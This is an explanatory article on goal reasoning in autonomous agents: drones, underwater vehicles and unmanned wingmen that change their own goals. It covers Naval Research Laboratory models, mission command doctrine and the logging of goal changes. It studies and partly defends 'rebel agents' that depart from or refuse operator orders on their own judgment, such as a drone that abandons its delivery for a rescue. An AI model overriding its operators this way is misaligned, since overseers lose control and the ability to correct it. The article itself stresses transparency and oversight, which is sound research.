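# Explaining autonomous goal changes to human supervisors and teammates

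## What a machine goal change is and why a supervisor asks for reasons

Some autonomous machines can change their goals while they work. An unmanned submarine may break off a survey and retreat because its software has inferred that a hostile vessel is near. The deliberation behind such a change is called *goal reasoning*. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes it as a process in which an intelligent agent keeps reasoning about the goals it is pursuing and may change them. The supervisor then has to deal with behaviour that nobody ordered, often without seeing what caused it. A group at the US Naval Research Laboratory, led by David Aha, did much of the early work on how such a machine might explain its behaviour to the people responsible for it.

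### Agents, goals, plans and orders

An *agent* here is a program that takes in observations, chooses actions and carries them out, often by steering a vehicle. The *operator*, or supervisor, gives the agent its goals and can stop or redirect it. A teammate works beside the agent and may lack that authority. A *goal* is a condition the agent tries to bring about, such as a parcel being at a certain address, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to achieve the goal.

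In textbook automated planning, a planner receives an initial state i, a goal g and a model of the available actions, and computes a plan π = ⟨a1, …, an⟩ that leads from i to g. Nobody monitors the execution, and the agent cannot change g. Later systems relax these limits. When the world turns out differently from the model, an agent can replan, which means keeping g and computing a new π. A *goal change* replaces g itself with another goal g′. Aha cites a formal model by Michael Cox, in which a function β takes the current state s and the current goal g and returns a goal, possibly the same one. The agent may drop a goal, adopt a new one, postpone one, shift its priority or alter it. In a toy example from Cox's work with stacked blocks, an agent that cannot place block B stably on block A alters its goal to having B on A, whether or not it is stable.

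The U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines an order as a communication that conveys instructions from superiors to subordinates. People who give orders usually also expect the job to go a certain way, and they leave most of those expectations unsaid. A *departure* is any behaviour that differs from what the operator ordered or expected, so it can come from a different plan as easily as from a different goal. The two kinds of departure can look alike from a distance.

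### One delivery, four flights

*Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, 2018) works through an example in which an operator questions a drone and the drone answers. The researchers wrote both the questions and the answers themselves to illustrate what a future system would need to produce.

A delivery drone sits near one corner of a map with a parcel close by. The drop-off point is on the far side of the map, and a lake lies directly between it and the parcel. The drone has orders to deliver the parcel and return to its starting position. Its operator is elsewhere.

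On the simplest flight, the drone goes directly to the parcel, then to the drop-off, then home. Its plan and goal both match what the operator expected, so there is almost nothing to explain.

Now suppose the drone's software treats flight over water as dangerous and the operator does not know this. The drone takes a slightly longer route around the lake. Its goal is still the one it received, and its plan did not change in flight, since it planned the detour from the start. The plan differs from the one the operator expected only because of a preference in the software that the operator cannot see. The drone cannot detect this difference. When the operator asks whether this was the most efficient plan, the scripted answer is yes, it was the most direct route "given my preferences".

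In another version, the operator knows about the water. At the lake's edge, the drone detects a large fire in its path and replans, flying clockwise around the lake. After the drop-off, its fuel is lower than expected, and the only feasible way home crosses the water. The drone has changed its plan twice but not its goal, since it still delivers the parcel and returns. The operator sees neither the fire nor the fuel reading. Dannenhauer and colleagues note that an observer could reasonably conclude from the track alone that the drone had picked up a second package where the fire was and delivered it somewhere by the lake.

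The flight home is still a borderline case. The drone's scripted reason is that its desire to return home outweighed its preference to stay off the water, so a preference did lose priority, though only one about means. If the operator had written "stay off the water" into the order, the same flight would count as altering the goal. The line between plan and goal depends partly on how much the order specifies.

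The last version is a goal change under any interpretation. On its way, the drone detects a serious car crash. It suspends or abandons the delivery, adopts the goal of helping the victims and airlifts the driver to a hospital (current drones may not be able to do this). The extra weight uses so much fuel that the drone can no longer make the delivery and goes home, completing only the "return" half of its order. The operator cannot see the crash, the injuries or the fuel level, and may not know that the drone is programmed to put preventing loss of life ahead of delivering parcels.

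In both the lake detour and the crash, the operator first asks whether the drone was pursuing another goal. The answer is no in one case and yes in the other. Dannenhauer and colleagues add that an operator who knows an agent can change its own goals may come to suspect that any odd behaviour reflects a goal change. Operators may therefore want explanations even on flights where the agent never changes its goal.

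### Why anyone hands over the choice of goal

Designers could avoid all this by building agents that never change their own goals. Aha names two conditions, either of which would make such agents good enough. The first is that an operator is always available to control the agent continuously. The second is that the designers can write a complete function F: S → G, which gives the right goal for every situation the agent might meet, so the agent only has to look it up. Goal reasoning is for environments where neither condition holds.

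It is easy to find cases where the first fails. An underwater vehicle can be out of contact with its operators for weeks. A fighter pilot in charge of several unmanned wingmen may be distracted or may have left the fight. Links to forces on land are fragile too. The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026) reports US Army guidance, dated October 2026, in which the Army calls its communications "overly reliant on vulnerable space-based links".

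Nobody can list in advance every situation that a vehicle will meet at sea or in combat. An agent still needs some rules for choosing goals, and the laboratory's own demonstration shows how few situations these rules can cover. Aha's group put its software on a small, low-cost underwater vehicle with three goals, which were to reach a starting point, survey an area and return. The researchers then simulated a surface vessel crossing the area. Its engine noise alone was unexpected but did not lead to a new goal. When the vessel sent active sonar pings, the software inferred that it was hostile and retreated to a safe point, then resumed the survey after the pings stopped. The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in six trials in the water at the laboratory's Chesapeake Bay site. These results are good evidence that the method runs on a vehicle with very little computing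 power, but weak evidence that it can handle the unlisted situations that motivate the approach, because the designers had written a rule for the event they staged.

If the operator is out of reach, the agent's reasons for changing its goal won't reach them until contact returns. If the operator is in contact and only the rules are incomplete, the agent could ask before changing its goal. According to Aha, most goal reasoning agents follow their commands unless they are operating fully autonomously, for instance because the operator is unavailable, and even then they stay within the operator's intent. He contrasts them with *rebel agents*, which can object to or refuse a command while the operator is available, for reasons ranging from better information to ethics.

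### Mission command

Armies faced the same difficulty long before they could delegate to software. The US Army calls its answer *mission command*, and traces it to Prussian reformers who saw that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The Army manual's reasons are close to Aha's: no plan can cover every possibility, and no one person knows enough to make every important decision.

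Under mission command, orders state the results to achieve and leave the method to the subordinate. The *commander's intent*, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, takes precedence over the order. *Disciplined initiative* is the duty to follow the order until it no longer suits the situation, then act to fulfill the intent. A subordinate may therefore replace an assigned task as well as its plan, but not the purpose the task serves. Before departing from an order, subordinates consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent.

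The drone meets that standard when it flies around a fire to deliver a parcel, because the detour plainly serves the purpose of the order. Airlifting a crash victim serves a purpose the order never mentioned. A soldier who did it would have to appeal to something outside the mission, such as the law and professional ethic that govern all Army decisions. A drone has only the priorities its designers gave it, which the operator may never have seen.

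The doctrine does not treat departing and reporting as alternatives. What varies with urgency is the order in which they happen:

- If time permits, subordinates try to tell the commander about the new situation and the action they recommend.
- As far as they can, they report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically forbids it.
- If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to vanish, they must depart from their orders, and they report when they are able to.
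- If they are unsure whether to call or to act on a fleeting opportunity, they should act, provided they can do so within the intent.

According to the U.S. Army, an early report of what a subordinate intends lets the commander work out what it means for the rest of the force and start supporting actions. Commanders also have a personal stake, because they remain solely responsible for what subordinates do with the authority delegated to them.

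Mission command carries over imperfectly to machines because it presupposes competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding that soldiers build through years of common training. A commander can fill in the gaps in a two-sentence report from a familiar subordinate. An operator usually has much less background knowledge of a piece of software, and so needs a fuller report. Even writers who want to extend mission command to human-machine teams tend to keep the initiative with people. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (War on the Rocks, 2025) opens with a scenario set in 2028 in which algorithms generate options for where to engage the enemy, and platoon leaders refine them and issue the guidance.

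### The naval research programme

Aha's group belongs to the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence, part of the Naval Research Laboratory. He credits Cox with steering the group towards goal reasoning. Its research on the subject began with goal-driven autonomy, a model it published in 2010. In this model, the agent compares what it observes with what it expected, guesses the cause of any mismatch and decides whether to take up a new goal. The sponsors Aha thanks are the laboratory, the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the research and engineering side of the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

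The group's best-known application is the Tactical Battle Manager, software that flies unmanned wingmen for a human pilot in air combat beyond visual range. According to C4ISRNET's *Naval Research Laboratory explores autonomous UAVs* (2017), the project started in 2013 with goal reasoning as a main aim, and real-world use was still some years away in 2017. *NRL's UAV 'Wingman' Technology Used in Air Combat Trials* (Parry, 2017) lists the Navy's and the Air Force's aviation research organisations as partners. In simulated four-against-four battles, the software beat an expert-written rival 165 times and lost 5. It changed its goals about five times more often than a version that could recognise only incoming missiles as surprises. Fighter pilots who led one to three simulated wingmen said that the software lightened their workload and helped them complete their missions.

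Wins, workload and opinions are reasonable measures of a wingman, but they don't show whether a pilot could tell a sound change of target from a mistaken one. A wingman that changes goals more often gives its pilot more such changes to assess. In a paper from the same laboratory, Dannenhauer and colleagues observed that the goal reasoning agents already working in human-agent teams, including this one, did not explicitly explain their behaviour to their teammates.

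Dannenhauer and colleagues argue that the ability to rebel makes an agent less predictable to those who work with it, so any agent with this ability should be able to explain itself. If it can't, they expect that a person who would need to ask tens or hundreds of questions to understand a puzzling flight may just label the machine untrustworthy and stop using it. Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and wants agents to be transparent so that teammates can calibrate their trust and make appropriate decisions. Calibration matters because an operator who simply trusts the agent more in every case may accept a bad goal change as readily as a good one.

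### When a departure is warranted

We call a departure *warranted* if the operator would have approved it given the facts available at the time, including those only the agent had sensed. Without the agent's facts, the detour around the fire would fail this test merely because the operator was elsewhere. The outcome doesn't count, because a drone can crash on a sensible detour and a reckless shortcut can succeed by luck. Army doctrine similarly asks commanders to stand behind good-faith mistakes in training.

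The standard is easy to apply to the fire but harder to apply to the lake detour. The drone's stated reason is that flying over the water is too dangerous, which the operator has no way to check. Perhaps the drone cannot survive landing in water, or perhaps someone set the preference for an older model and forgot it. The crash depends on details the example leaves out. Most operators would give up an ordinary delivery to help a badly injured driver, but many would not if the parcel held blood for a surgeon or an ambulance was already pulling up, and the drone might not have either piece of information. An operator might also approve something wrong or forbid something right, and in those cases the standard measures only agreement with the operator.

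How much an operator can do with a good explanation depends on when it arrives. Learning late about the lake detour does little harm. In the crash case, the operator can no longer choose between the driver and the delivery once the drone has used its fuel on the airlift, so even a true and complete explanation at the debriefing comes too late to affect that flight. Dannenhauer and colleagues set their dialogues after the flight to keep the example simple, but they note that operators may have to decide under severe time constraints whether to abort a mission. An operator therefore needs enough explanation to judge whether the departure is warranted while it is still possible to stop or redirect the machine. Whether any existing method of explanation provides this has to be tested, and a higher score on a trust questionnaire does not show that it does.

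## How an agent changes its goal and what record it keeps

A machine can explain a goal change to an operator only from what it stored at the time or what it can still work out afterwards, and both depend on how it changes goals. Goal-driven autonomy, the model that started the Naval Research Laboratory's work on the subject, divides the change into steps, each of which produces a result that a later explanation may need.

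### The goal-driven autonomy loop

The loop begins with a planner that models outside events, such as a shift in the wind, as well as the agent's own actions. The planner returns a plan and a list of expectations χ = ⟨χ1, …, χn⟩, where χi describes the states the agent expects after the plan's i-th action, ai. Aha does not assume that the model is complete or correct, so the expectations can be wrong before the agent has moved. For example, if a drone's model understates how much fuel the drone burns in a headwind, every expectation of remaining fuel will be too high.

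*Discrepancy detection* compares the expectation χi with what the agent observes after action ai, and outputs a discrepancy d if the observation violates the expectation. It can flag mismatches that need no response. Kondrakunta and Gogineni, in *Toward Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, therefore distinguish an anomaly, which is any mismatch, from a problem, which is a mismatch the agent needs to act on. In the laboratory's underwater trials, the engine noise was only an anomaly, while the sonar pings were a problem. The step can also miss things, because the agent notices only what its expectations cover. A drone that expects certain positions and fuel levels will fly over a car crash without detecting a discrepancy, unless its designers also gave it an expectation about injured people.

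*Diagnosis*, which the technical papers call "explanation generation", takes the discrepancy and the states before and after it, and produces a hypothesis e about the cause. Aha's group has used an abductive method, which reasons backwards from an effect to events that would explain it. During this search, the agent may revise its assumptions about the initial state or about how other agents act. Several causes can fit the same evidence. For example, a low fuel reading could come from a leak, a headwind or a faulty gauge. Sometimes no known cause fits. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014) describes an agent called FoolMeTwice that then hypothesises a new type of event and uses it to interpret later observations.

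*Goal formulation* takes the discrepancy, the diagnosis and the new state, and produces a new goal g′. In the simplest agents, it follows a rule that the designers wrote. The agent M-ARTUE instead scores every possible goal on its social, exploratory and opportunity value, and weights each score by how urgent that need currently is. For the Tactical Battle Manager, Roberts and colleagues planned a system of desires and drives. If an enemy shoots down a manned aircraft, the loss triggers a desire to ensure human safety, and a drive turns that desire into the goal of defending the crash site. Even with a correct diagnosis, goal formulation can produce an unsuitable goal if the rule or the weights do not fit the situation.

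*Goal management* takes g′ and the set of pending goals, updates the set, and picks the next goal for the planner. It can rank the goals badly or discard one the operator still wanted.

At each step, the agent treats the output of the previous step as fact. An agent that wrongly diagnoses an enemy attack may then formulate a goal that would be sensible if it were under attack. An operator who hears only the new goal and the rule behind it will find nothing wrong, because the mistake lies in the diagnosis. The record therefore has to hold the output of every step. Aha notes that goal-driven autonomy does not specify which algorithms or data representations to use, so whether the record does this is up to the designer.

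### Cox's chain of transformations

The function β in Cox's model, which takes a state and a goal and returns a goal, gives only the start and the end of a change. Between them, Cox places a set of transformations Δ = {δ | δ: G → G}, each of which turns one goal into another. They include deleting a goal, replacing it with a subgoal and leaving it as it is. The agent selects a sequence of them, so that

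δn(… δ2(δ1(g)) …) = g′.

In the drone's case, g is "parcel delivered and drone at home". A deletion δ1 leaves "drone at home", and an insertion δ2 then gives "driver at the hospital and drone at home". If δ1 had postponed the delivery instead, the drone would fly the same route to the hospital but reconsider the delivery afterwards. Nobody who saw only the current goal could tell whether the delivery had been deleted or postponed.

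Each goal transformation has a name, an input goal, preconditions and a result, just as physical actions do in a planner. Dannenhauer and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore store a trace of its goal operations much as it stores a plan, although researchers have fully formalised only some of the operations. The trace would not always be enough to explain a change. When the block-stacking agent settles for having B on A instead of stably on A, people can make sense of the step only if they can see that the agent's ontology, its hierarchy of concepts, lists "on" as closely related to "stable-on".

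### The Goal Lifecycle

Goal-driven autonomy has no explicit way to represent constraints on a goal or to suspend a goal whose plan the agent cannot carry out. Aha says these limits motivated a fuller model, the *Goal Lifecycle*, which Roberts and colleagues presented in 2014. A goal passes through a series of modes, and the agent applies a strategy to move it from one to the next. The agent *formulates* a goal by creating it with its initial constraints, and *selects* it by deciding to pursue it. It then *expands* the goal by generating one or more ways to achieve it, *commits* to one of these expansions and *dispatches* it for execution. An expansion is often a plan, but it can also be a simple rule or a switch of behaviour.

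While the agent executes the expansion, it monitors the result and evaluates any notable event. Roberts and colleagues illustrate the possible responses with a vehicle that has to travel from x to y. It should stay inside a preferred corridor if possible and must stay inside a larger box. The current differs from what the planner expected and pushes the vehicle out of the corridor. It can then respond in any of these ways:

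- *Continue*, if the deviation does not affect the goal.
- *Adjust* its model, for example by widening the corridor to match the drift it has observed. This does not resolve the goal by itself.
- *Repair* the plan, for example by allowing more time.
- *Re-expand* the goal, which means planning again from scratch, perhaps because an obstacle blocks the route.
- *Defer* the goal because conditions are unfavourable, but keep it for later.
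- *Formulate* a different goal g′ and abandon the old one.
- *Drop* the goal altogether, which it can do from any active mode.

Deferring, replacing and dropping count as goal changes here, while continuing, repairing and re-expanding do not. Adjusting is sometimes a goal change. For example, widening the corridor relaxes part of the agent's order if the operator drew the corridor, but only corrects a forecast if the corridor was the planner's prediction.

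Roberts and colleagues use the same diagram for ordinary replanning and goal-driven autonomy, but each uses a different set of these strategies. An operator who knows which strategies a machine has can therefore rule out some explanations of its behaviour in advance.

To choose among strategies, the agent keeps a *goal memory*, a table with a row for each goal and a column for each criterion. The criteria include priority, how far the goal has progressed, and measures such as cost and risk. Another is inertia, a bias against changing course that depends partly on the resources the agent has already committed. Roberts and colleagues treat the choice as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. If M is the current state of the goal memory, r a strategy, rew the reward and T(M, r, M′) the probability that r leads to M′, the best achievable value is

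V*(M) = max over r of [ rew(M, r) + γ Σ T(M, r, M′) V*(M′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states M′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

An agent that works this way abandons a delivery because another strategy scored higher. That reason is accurate, but an operator can do little with it unless the agent also keeps the table entries used to calculate the score. For example, if inertia made the difference, the agent stayed with a goal partly because it had already used resources on it, and many operators would want to overrule that choice.

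### The trace of an abandoned delivery

Dannenhauer and colleagues wrote the drone's answers to its operator but not the record behind them. Suppose that the drone runs the goal-driven autonomy loop, can defer goals, already has the parcel on board and has an expectation that covers injured people. Using the positions on their map, its trace might look like this:

1. Order from the operator: parcel at row 1, column 8, then drone at row 7, column 0.
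2. Plan and expectations: fly to the parcel, pick it up, fly to the drop-off, release it, fly home, with an expected position and fuel level after each action.
3. Observation at row 3, column 6: a wrecked car and an injured driver.
4. Discrepancy: the expected state includes no injured person.
5. Diagnosis: a serious car accident.
6. New goal: driver at the hospital (row 6, column 9). Source: the designers' rule about preventing loss of life.
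7. Goal management: hospital first, delivery deferred, return still pending.
8. Plan and expectations for the airlift, including the fuel level on arrival.
9. Discrepancy at the hospital: less fuel than expected. Diagnosis: the driver's weight.
10. Delivery selected again. The planner finds no plan that the remaining fuel allows. Delivery dropped.
11. Return selected, planned and completed, with the parcel still on board.

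The drone changed its goal twice, for different reasons: it deferred the delivery at the crash and abandoned it at the hospital. To judge the first change, an operator would want to know how much fuel the drone expected to have on arrival. If the plan for the airlift already showed too little fuel for the delivery, the drone gave up the delivery when it picked up the driver. If the plan showed enough, the drone expected to do both, and its model was wrong about the weight. The scripted answers are consistent with both explanations, but the drone's stored expectations would show which is correct.

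The trace also shows that the drone formulated only one goal, with no sign that it considered calling an ambulance or asking the operator. Neither of its two diagnoses includes a measure of confidence. In the scripted dialogue, the drone's only evidence for the rescue is that the injuries "looked serious".

Existing systems keep only part of such a list. According to Dannenhauer and colleagues, the Goal Lifecycle's formalism contains some of the information, but it is an open problem whether that is enough to answer every question a user might ask. MIDCA, a software architecture that Cox and others developed, keeps a trace of how it selected goals and how it detected and diagnosed discrepancies. But some of its goal transformations can happen in the part of the program that monitors the program's reasoning, and explaining these requires a trace of that part too.

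### Goal provenance

A chronological log shows what came before a goal change, but not which entries the change depended on. The drone logged its position and fuel many times before it reached the crash, and none of those readings affected the new goal. *Goal provenance* is the set of data and commitments behind a goal: the observations and diagnosis that led to it, the rule or person it came from, the constraints on it, and the resources the agent has assigned to it.

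The Goal Lifecycle stores much of this in a *goal node*, Ng = ⟨Cg, Xg, x, o⟩, where Cg is the set of constraints, Xg the possible expansions, x the expansion the agent has chosen and o the current mode. Roberts and colleagues divide Cg into the constraints that came with the goal, for instance from the operator, and those the agent added while refining it. If a drone flies around a lake and the node lists "stay off the water" among the added constraints, the operator can tell that this constraint was not part of the order. Roberts and colleagues also suggest that the goal memory may need extra columns for book-keeping, including a goal's parent and its alternative expansions.

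In related work on plans, *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) describes a planner that outputs the dependencies between the elements of its plan in PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from. A person can then trace what an action depends on and check what would happen without it. The demonstration covers only plans that the planner has already finished. The paper lists using provenance inside the planner during replanning as future work, which would be closer to a goal change during execution.

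Another source of provenance is the structure of the goals. Many planners break a job into named tasks, and a name such as "prepare the dish" need not correspond to anything a sensor could confirm. In a *hierarchical goal network*, every element is a condition of the world, such as the agent having each ingredient before it starts the recipe. Roberts, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Goal Networks for Adaptive AI Systems*, argue that this gives a clear way to state a system's rationale, for example that a robot opened a door to support the delivery of an item. They have also combined these networks with the Goal Lifecycle and found this useful for tracking goals through a robotic system.

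Links of this kind explain subgoals well, because each one points to the goal above it, but they can't explain the top of the hierarchy. The network would show that the drone flew to the hospital to save the driver, but it contains no higher goal that explains why saving the driver outranks delivering the parcel. The designers set that ranking, just as the operator set the delivery goal. The source of the ranking is still worth recording, because it lets the operator see whose priority caused the drone to divert from the delivery.

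### Goal monitors

An agent that adopts a goal for a reason should give up the goal when the reason no longer holds. A *goal monitor* is software that checks whether the reason still holds. In *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents*, Zohreh Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019) built monitors from the agent's diagnoses and tested them in the video game Minecraft.

An agent named Steve has the goal of collecting seven pieces of wood. On the way to a tree, its health drops unexpectedly. It can't see the cause, but a skeleton archer may have shot it, or it may have set off an arrow trap. The agent keeps both hypotheses and forms a goal for each, to get rid of the skeleton or to get rid of the trap. It ranks the hypotheses, starts on the first and attaches a monitor to each. A monitor is a triple (p′, ga, g), where p′ is the assumed fact, ga is the general goal of dealing with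 the danger and g is the specific goal that depends on p′. If the agent observes that p′ is true, it switches to g. If it comes to believe that p′ is false, it removes g and moves on to the next candidate. When no candidates remain, it abandons ga.

Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox compared this agent with two others. One diagnosed its injuries and formulated goals in the same way but had no monitors. The other followed its original plan and ignored the danger. Each agent played the same 50 random maps at each of four difficulty levels, with five skeletons and zero, two, four or six traps, and was scored on the number of trees it harvested. Without traps, the two diagnosing agents did about equally well, because both guessed skeleton first and were right. With traps, the agent with monitors did better, because the one without them kept hunting a skeleton while the trap went on hurting it. At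 six traps, the agent without monitors scored slightly below the one that ignored the danger, which shows that acting on a wrong diagnosis without revisiting it can be worse than no goal reasoning at all.

The test was easy in one important respect, because the agent's model included the only two things that could hurt Steve. A monitor can't help when the true cause is missing from the agent's list of possible causes. The agent also had no probabilities for its hypotheses, which Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox leave to future work.

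Monitors can help supervisors as well as improve performance, because each one briefly describes what would make the agent change its goal, and it is available as soon as the agent adopts that goal. A drone with a monitor on "the driver needs transport" could give up the rescue when an ambulance arrived and resume the delivery. An operator who could read that condition while the drone was still hovering over the crash, and who knew that an ambulance was two minutes away, could tell the drone.

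### What to store and what to recompute

Dannenhauer and colleagues ask whether agents that keep full records will run out of space. They imagine an agent that has executed hundreds or thousands of actions since its operator last gave it a goal. In that time it has suspended the goal, chosen another, returned to the first and replanned because the old plan was no longer valid. At each change it rejected alternatives, and the operator may later ask about any of them. The agent can store the alternatives or compute them when the operator asks.

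If a hypothetical underwater vehicle changes its goal 20 times on a long mission and each time rejects ten plans of 200 actions, storing all the rejected plans means keeping 40,000 actions, each with an expected state. The vehicle could instead store 20 snapshots and recreate the plans from them. When the onboard computer is small, this difference is a strong argument for recomputing.

Recomputing also has drawbacks. The operator has to wait for the planner, and according to Roberts and colleagues, decisions in air combat have to be made within seconds. The result may also differ from what the agent originally considered. Agents such as FoolMeTwice change their models as they learn, so planning from an old state with the current model can produce an alternative the agent never had. Planners that use random sampling can give a different answer on every run. To recreate the decision faithfully,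 the snapshot has to include the model the agent had at the time and any random numbers the planner drew.

Dannenhauer and colleagues leave open whether an agent should store rejected goals and plans or recompute them, and suggest that the choice may depend on the hardware, how quickly people need answers and what they are likely to ask. It seems reasonable to treat goals and plans differently. Rejected goals are few, and each takes up only a few lines with its score and the reason for rejecting it, while rejected plans are long and numerous. An agent could store every goal it considered and recompute the plans, which would preserve what an operator most needs to judge a goal change.

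### Is goal reasoning just planning?

In *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, Paredes and Ruml (2017) accept that agents should be able to choose among goals, but doubt that this requires a component separate from the planner. They question experiments by Klenk, Molineaux and Aha in which an agent with a goal reasoner beat both an agent that planned once and one that kept replanning for its initial goal. Paredes and Ruml suspected that the planners in that comparison were too weak.

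To test this, they built a grid game called Harvester World, which imitates three of the original scenarios. A harvester earns 50 points for each load of food it brings to base, pays 1 point per move and loses 10 whenever it shares a cell with an enemy. It can see only its immediate surroundings. Their planner uses *hindsight optimisation*. For each available action a in state s, it samples N complete worlds w1, …, wN that are consistent with what the agent believes, finds the best plan in each world as if everything in it were visible, and averages the results:

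Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + (1/N) Σ plancost(s′, wi).

C is the cost of the action, and s′ is the state it leads to. The agent takes the action with the lowest Q and then starts again.

The planner behaved much as a goal reasoner would. On its way to food at position 7, the harvester found food at position 4, took it and turned back to base. In another test, it gave up on food that turned out to be behind obstacles. In the third scenario, it took its defender along before any enemy had appeared. The evidence is thin because two of the scenarios used one map each and the third used ten. Paredes and Ruml did not run a goal reasoner in Harvester World or their own planner in the original simulations, so they showed that a planner can produce these behaviours, but not that it does so as well as the system they criticise.

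They also say that a single planner would not work for problems on the scale that battalion commanders handle, and propose using several planners at different levels of abstraction instead. In the simplest arrangement, a high-level planner chooses actions such as "rescue survivors", and each action becomes the goal of a planner below it. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is speculation.

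Researchers on goal reasoning had already accepted that it is closely related to planning. Roberts and colleagues derived the Goal Lifecycle from a theory of planning and modeled the choice of strategy as a Markov decision process, which is a planning problem. Aha mentions a view of goal reasoning as a method for monitoring plans. A later workshop paper, *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* (2022), identifies the minimal changes that classical planning needs before an agent can change its goals during execution, and calls the result "classical goal reasoning".

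There are two stronger replies to Paredes and Ruml. First, they leave out the part of goal-driven autonomy that estimates the state of the world and updates the model, which includes diagnosis. Their planner samples only worlds that its model allows, and it knows in advance how the enemy moves. An agent that meets something outside its model has nothing suitable to sample. Second, their planner needs a reward for everything that matters. It is easy to assign fifty points to food and minus ten to an enemy, but someone who wanted the same planner to fly the delivery drone would have to put a number on a driver's life and another on a parcel. Aha argues for goal reasoning because it is difficult to specify the right goal for every situation in advance, and a complete reward function is another way of specifying that goal.

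The dispute matters for explanation because the two designs leave different records. The harvester's objective is always to collect as many points as possible, so when it gives up on the unreachable food, there is no step at which it drops a goal. If an operator asked whether it had changed its goal, "yes" and "no" would both be defensible. When it brings the defender along, the reason is an average over ten imagined worlds with enemies in different places. A goal-driven agent would have stored a diagnosis such as "enemy nearby", which a person with better information could reject. But the planner computes a value for each of the eight available actions at every step, so it can report how much lower each alternative scored. A goal reasoner that works from rules usually has no such margin to report.

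When an agent plans at several levels, whether a change counts as a new goal or a new plan depends on the level. If the drone's high-level planner replaces "deliver" with "rescue", it has changed its plan, while the planner below it has received a new goal. Either way, the drone has departed from the operator's order to deliver, and judging that departure still requires finding out how the designers weighed a life against a parcel.

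## Which reasons can justify departing from an order

A drone's record may show that it gave up its delivery because its designers ranked saving a life above delivering parcels. The operator still has to decide whether that reason justified departing from the order. Researchers who build machines that can refuse orders have proposed several overlapping lists of acceptable reasons, but an operator can check some of these reasons much more fully than others.

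### Six grounds for departing

*The Ideal Rebellion* (Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, 2018) gives three cases in which an agent may need to refuse an order: it knows something the human doesn't, it has a different mission from the teammate who is asking, or someone has asked it to do harm. *Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures* (Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux, 2020) adds a lack of resources, such as too little fuel to reach the destination. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) adds the limits of a robot's social role and the norms it has to respect. Standing constraints, such as a no-fly zone, bring the total to six grounds, and each needs its own kind of justification.

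| Ground | What the agent has to state | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Information the operator lacks | What it observed, where and when, and what it inferred | Images or a second sensor, and whether the inference follows |
| Conflicting orders | Both orders, who gave them, and why it cannot carry out both | The orders themselves and which one takes priority |
| Impossibility | What it tried or computed, and what is missing | Fuel, battery and position readings, and whether another plan would work |
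| Breach of a standing constraint | The constraint, who set it, and the action that would break it | Whether the constraint exists and still applies |
| Safety | Who or what could come to harm, and how | Whether anyone is in danger, and whether they have accepted the risk |
| Ethics | The norm and the reason behind it | Whether the norm fits the case, but no instrument reading can confirm its weight |

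The drone that said it flew around the lake "given my preferences" was relying on a standing constraint, but its answer included none of the information an operator would need to check it.

Most of the other reasons also involve information. Aha and Coman (2017) argue in *The AI Rebellion* that the agent and the person it refuses usually have access to different information, which can include the agent's own motivations. At the car crash, a photograph would have given the operator the information the drone had, but the operator could still have disagreed with the drone's priorities.

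A fuel gauge can show that an order is impossible to carry out, but the machine may have caused this by its own earlier choice, as the drone did when it airlifted the driver. A justification based on impossibility therefore has to include the decision that used up the fuel.

### Briggs and Scheutz's conditions

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, roboticists at Tufts University, start from the moment when a person tells a robot to do something, X. They propose that the robot should accept only if five conditions hold:

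1. *Knowledge*: it knows how to do X.
2. *Capacity*: it is physically able to do X.
3. *Goal priority and timing*: it is able to do X right now.
4. *Social role and obligation*: its role obliges it to do X.
5. *Normative permissibility*: doing X violates no norm.

They express the last two as a rule of logic:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ).

An agent adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to achieve φ and not permitted to leave it undone. The obligation depends on who gives the order. A supervisor can oblige the robot to adopt ordinary goals, but only an administrator can oblige it to adopt certain reserved ones. In the paper's example, the permission comes from a single principle, that any agent may decline a goal that could harm someone, including the robot itself. This principle applies regardless of how likely or serious the harm is.

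The robot's reply depends on where the process stops. If it has no script or plan for X, it says it does not know how to do X. If the rule does not produce the goal, a function looks up the fact that blocked the goal and turns it into a sentence. If the robot adopts the goal but the attempt fails, it looks for a stored reason for the failure, and if there is none, it says only that it cannot do X. If nothing fails, it says "okay".

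In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands at the edge of a surface, and a person tells it to walk forward. Its sonar detects no support ahead, so it refuses and says so. The person repeats the order, and the robot answers that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it and gives the order again, and the robot walks.

The two refusals came from different steps. The first time, the robot accepted the goal, but the attempt failed when the sonar check found the edge. By the second order, it already believed the support was missing, so the safety rule blocked the goal before any attempt. The robot had just as much information the second time but gave a vaguer reason. Someone who heard only the second refusal would have known there was a danger, but not what it was.

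The promise to catch the robot shows that an operator can respond to a robot's objection with new information. The robot accepted the promise without being able to verify it. That does little harm when only the robot could fall. But if an operator wrongly told a drone that the people below had left, the mistake could harm them.

Briggs and Scheutz describe the demonstration as a proof of concept, and they hand-wrote the function that finds the blocking fact for particular cases. The robot checks their five conditions when it receives an order. The delivery order would have passed all five at take-off, and the reason for abandoning it appeared only at the crash. To justify a goal change, an agent would have to keep checking the conditions throughout the mission.

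### Rebel agents

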